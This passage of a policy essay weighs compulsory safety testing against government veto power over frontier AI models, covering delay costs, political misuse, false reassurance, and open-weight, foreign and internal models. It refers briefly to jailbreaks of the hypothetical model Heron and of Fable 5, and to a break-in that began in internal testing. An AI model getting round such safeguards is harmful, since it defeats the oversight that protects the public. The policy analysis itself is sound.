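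A threshold based on revenue can miss a small company with a dangerous model. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that models from smaller companies might pose significant catastrophic risks in future, and told a state agency to review the law's definitions every year from 2027. A better rule might exempt small companies from full audits but still require a cheap screening test for any model above a certain level of ability. The common fund described earlier could pay for these tests.

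Companies also complain about having to follow different rules in each state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to work as a national standard. If more states require audits, they could avoid most of the duplication by accepting a single audit that covers all their requirements.

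### Delay

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, objected in June that restricting access to the best American models would undercut the strategy for winning the AI race with China (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)). If models' time horizons double about every four months, the time horizons of a competitor's models would grow by about 19 percent during a 30-day review that the competitor doesn't have to wait for.

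That is a drawback, but it doesn't grow with each release. If every American model waits 30 days, each one arrives a month late, so the lead shrinks by one month in total. It would shrink further only if developers needed the revenue or user data from one release to build the next. Testers can also begin while the developer is still finishing the model, so a 30-day review need not delay the launch by 30 days.

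The effect of losing a month depends on the size of the lead. In July, US government testers judged a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, comparable to an American model released about six months earlier, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The lead has since shrunk, so a lost month is now a larger share of it.

Suppose holding Heron back for a month would cost its developer and customers $500 million, and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by more than 0.5 percentage points. Few findings would meet that standard, and an authority that delayed every model with a narrow jailbreak would do more harm than good. The cost of delay is a reason to reserve blocks for the worst dangers, but only a weak reason to oppose tests that run alongside development and end in a report.

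### Political misuse of a veto

A government that can block a model can also threaten to block it in order to get something else. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, offers the example of an administration that secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. A president could also delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor the president's family had invested in, or demand changes to what a model says about politics.

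These examples are hypothetical, but the administration did have other disputes with Anthropic when it shut down Fable 5. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a term it usually applies to foreign adversaries. Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration, couldn't tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or an extreme view of national security. That uncertainty is damaging in itself, because other developers can't know whether to improve their safeguards or their relations with the White House.

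However, the administration did all this without a law that gave it a veto over AI models. It used export controls, which Congress had created for other purposes, and the Pentagon's label threatened Anthropic's contracts without any test result. Refusing to pass a licensing law would leave those powers in place. A law that set out when the government could block a model, and barred it from using other powers to do so, might make misuse harder.

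De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, distinguishes a governance process from a "reservation of discretion". A process has published thresholds, fixed timelines, understandable results, and someone who answers for them. The details of the tests can stay secret. For decades, export rules have stated the encryption strength that triggers a review, while the government's methods have stayed classified. An AI rule could likewise name the abilities that trigger a review.

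The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. The US Constitution may require some of these safeguards anyway. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether model weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections regardless. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court ruled that a censor must go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof there. An AI agency under the same rule could hold Heron for perhaps two weeks before it had to persuade a judge.

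These safeguards wouldn't stop a determined administration. Judges know little about jailbreaks and tend to defer to the government on national security. A court would still force officials to state a reason, which Anthropic didn't get on June 12.

### False reassurance

A passed test could make people less careful. Suppose testing halves the risk each time someone uses Heron for sensitive work, but three times as many companies use it that way because it is certified. The total risk rises by half. Fable 5 had passed an unusually thorough round of tests, and within days of its launch the government was treating a newly reported bypass as an emergency.

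Reports with a clear scope and an expiry date help, but it matters even more that a pass doesn't protect the developer in court. A developer that is still liable for harm after passing has a reason to want a test that finds problems. Early drafts of California's SB 813 would have given developers that protection, and with it a strong reason to look for the easiest verifier.

A veto could strengthen the reassurance. If an agency can block dangerous models and lets Heron through, many people will assume the government has judged it safe, even if the agency tested only for biological weapons.

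### Open, foreign and internal models

A veto would not work on some models. As Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them, so an authority can act only before publication. A US authority also can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing, and by mid-2026 Chinese models accounted for roughly 61 percent of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models.

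Blocking American models could push more customers towards these alternatives. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned that if the United States could cut off access overnight, it would harm American AI companies and the economies that depend on them. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reached the same conclusion from the shutdown. A predictable process would frighten customers less than an unpublished letter, but some might still leave.

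Testing is much less limited, because anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model without asking its developer. The US government has evaluated models from DeepSeek and Z.ai. Testers can't recall a dangerous model, but they can warn its users and tell defenders which attacks to prepare for. Inspecting a foreign developer's security or unreleased models still requires consent from the developer or its government.

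A government can reach models that a developer uses only internally, but a rule about releases doesn't apply to them. A release veto would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, which began in OpenAI's own testing. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential and written by the developer, but auditors inside the company could check them. An authority would need power over use as well as release to stop a dangerous internal model.

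### Objections to testing and objections to a veto

False reassurance and cost are objections to testing itself, since a misleading or unaffordable test does harm even if nobody has the power to block a model. Both problems come mostly from how the tests are designed. The risk of companies capturing the testing body is also an objection to testing, but it is a stronger objection to giving that body a veto, because a company gains far more from controlling a body that can shut out competitors than from controlling one that writes reports.

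The objections about delay, political misuse, and open or foreign models apply almost entirely to a veto. Someone who found all three decisive could still support compulsory tests with published results, fines large enough to matter, and a duty to fix serious problems. Internal models are a reason not to rely on a release veto, and they strengthen the case for testers inside the company.

A narrow veto still seems justified where a mistake would be irreversible. The jailbreak in Heron probably wouldn't justify one if the model ran only on its developer's servers, because the developer could patch the filters or withdraw the model within hours. If the developer planned to publish the weights on March 1, though, anyone could then remove the filters, and no later patch would reach the copies. The authority would have to decide by February 28, based on what Heron can do without safeguards.
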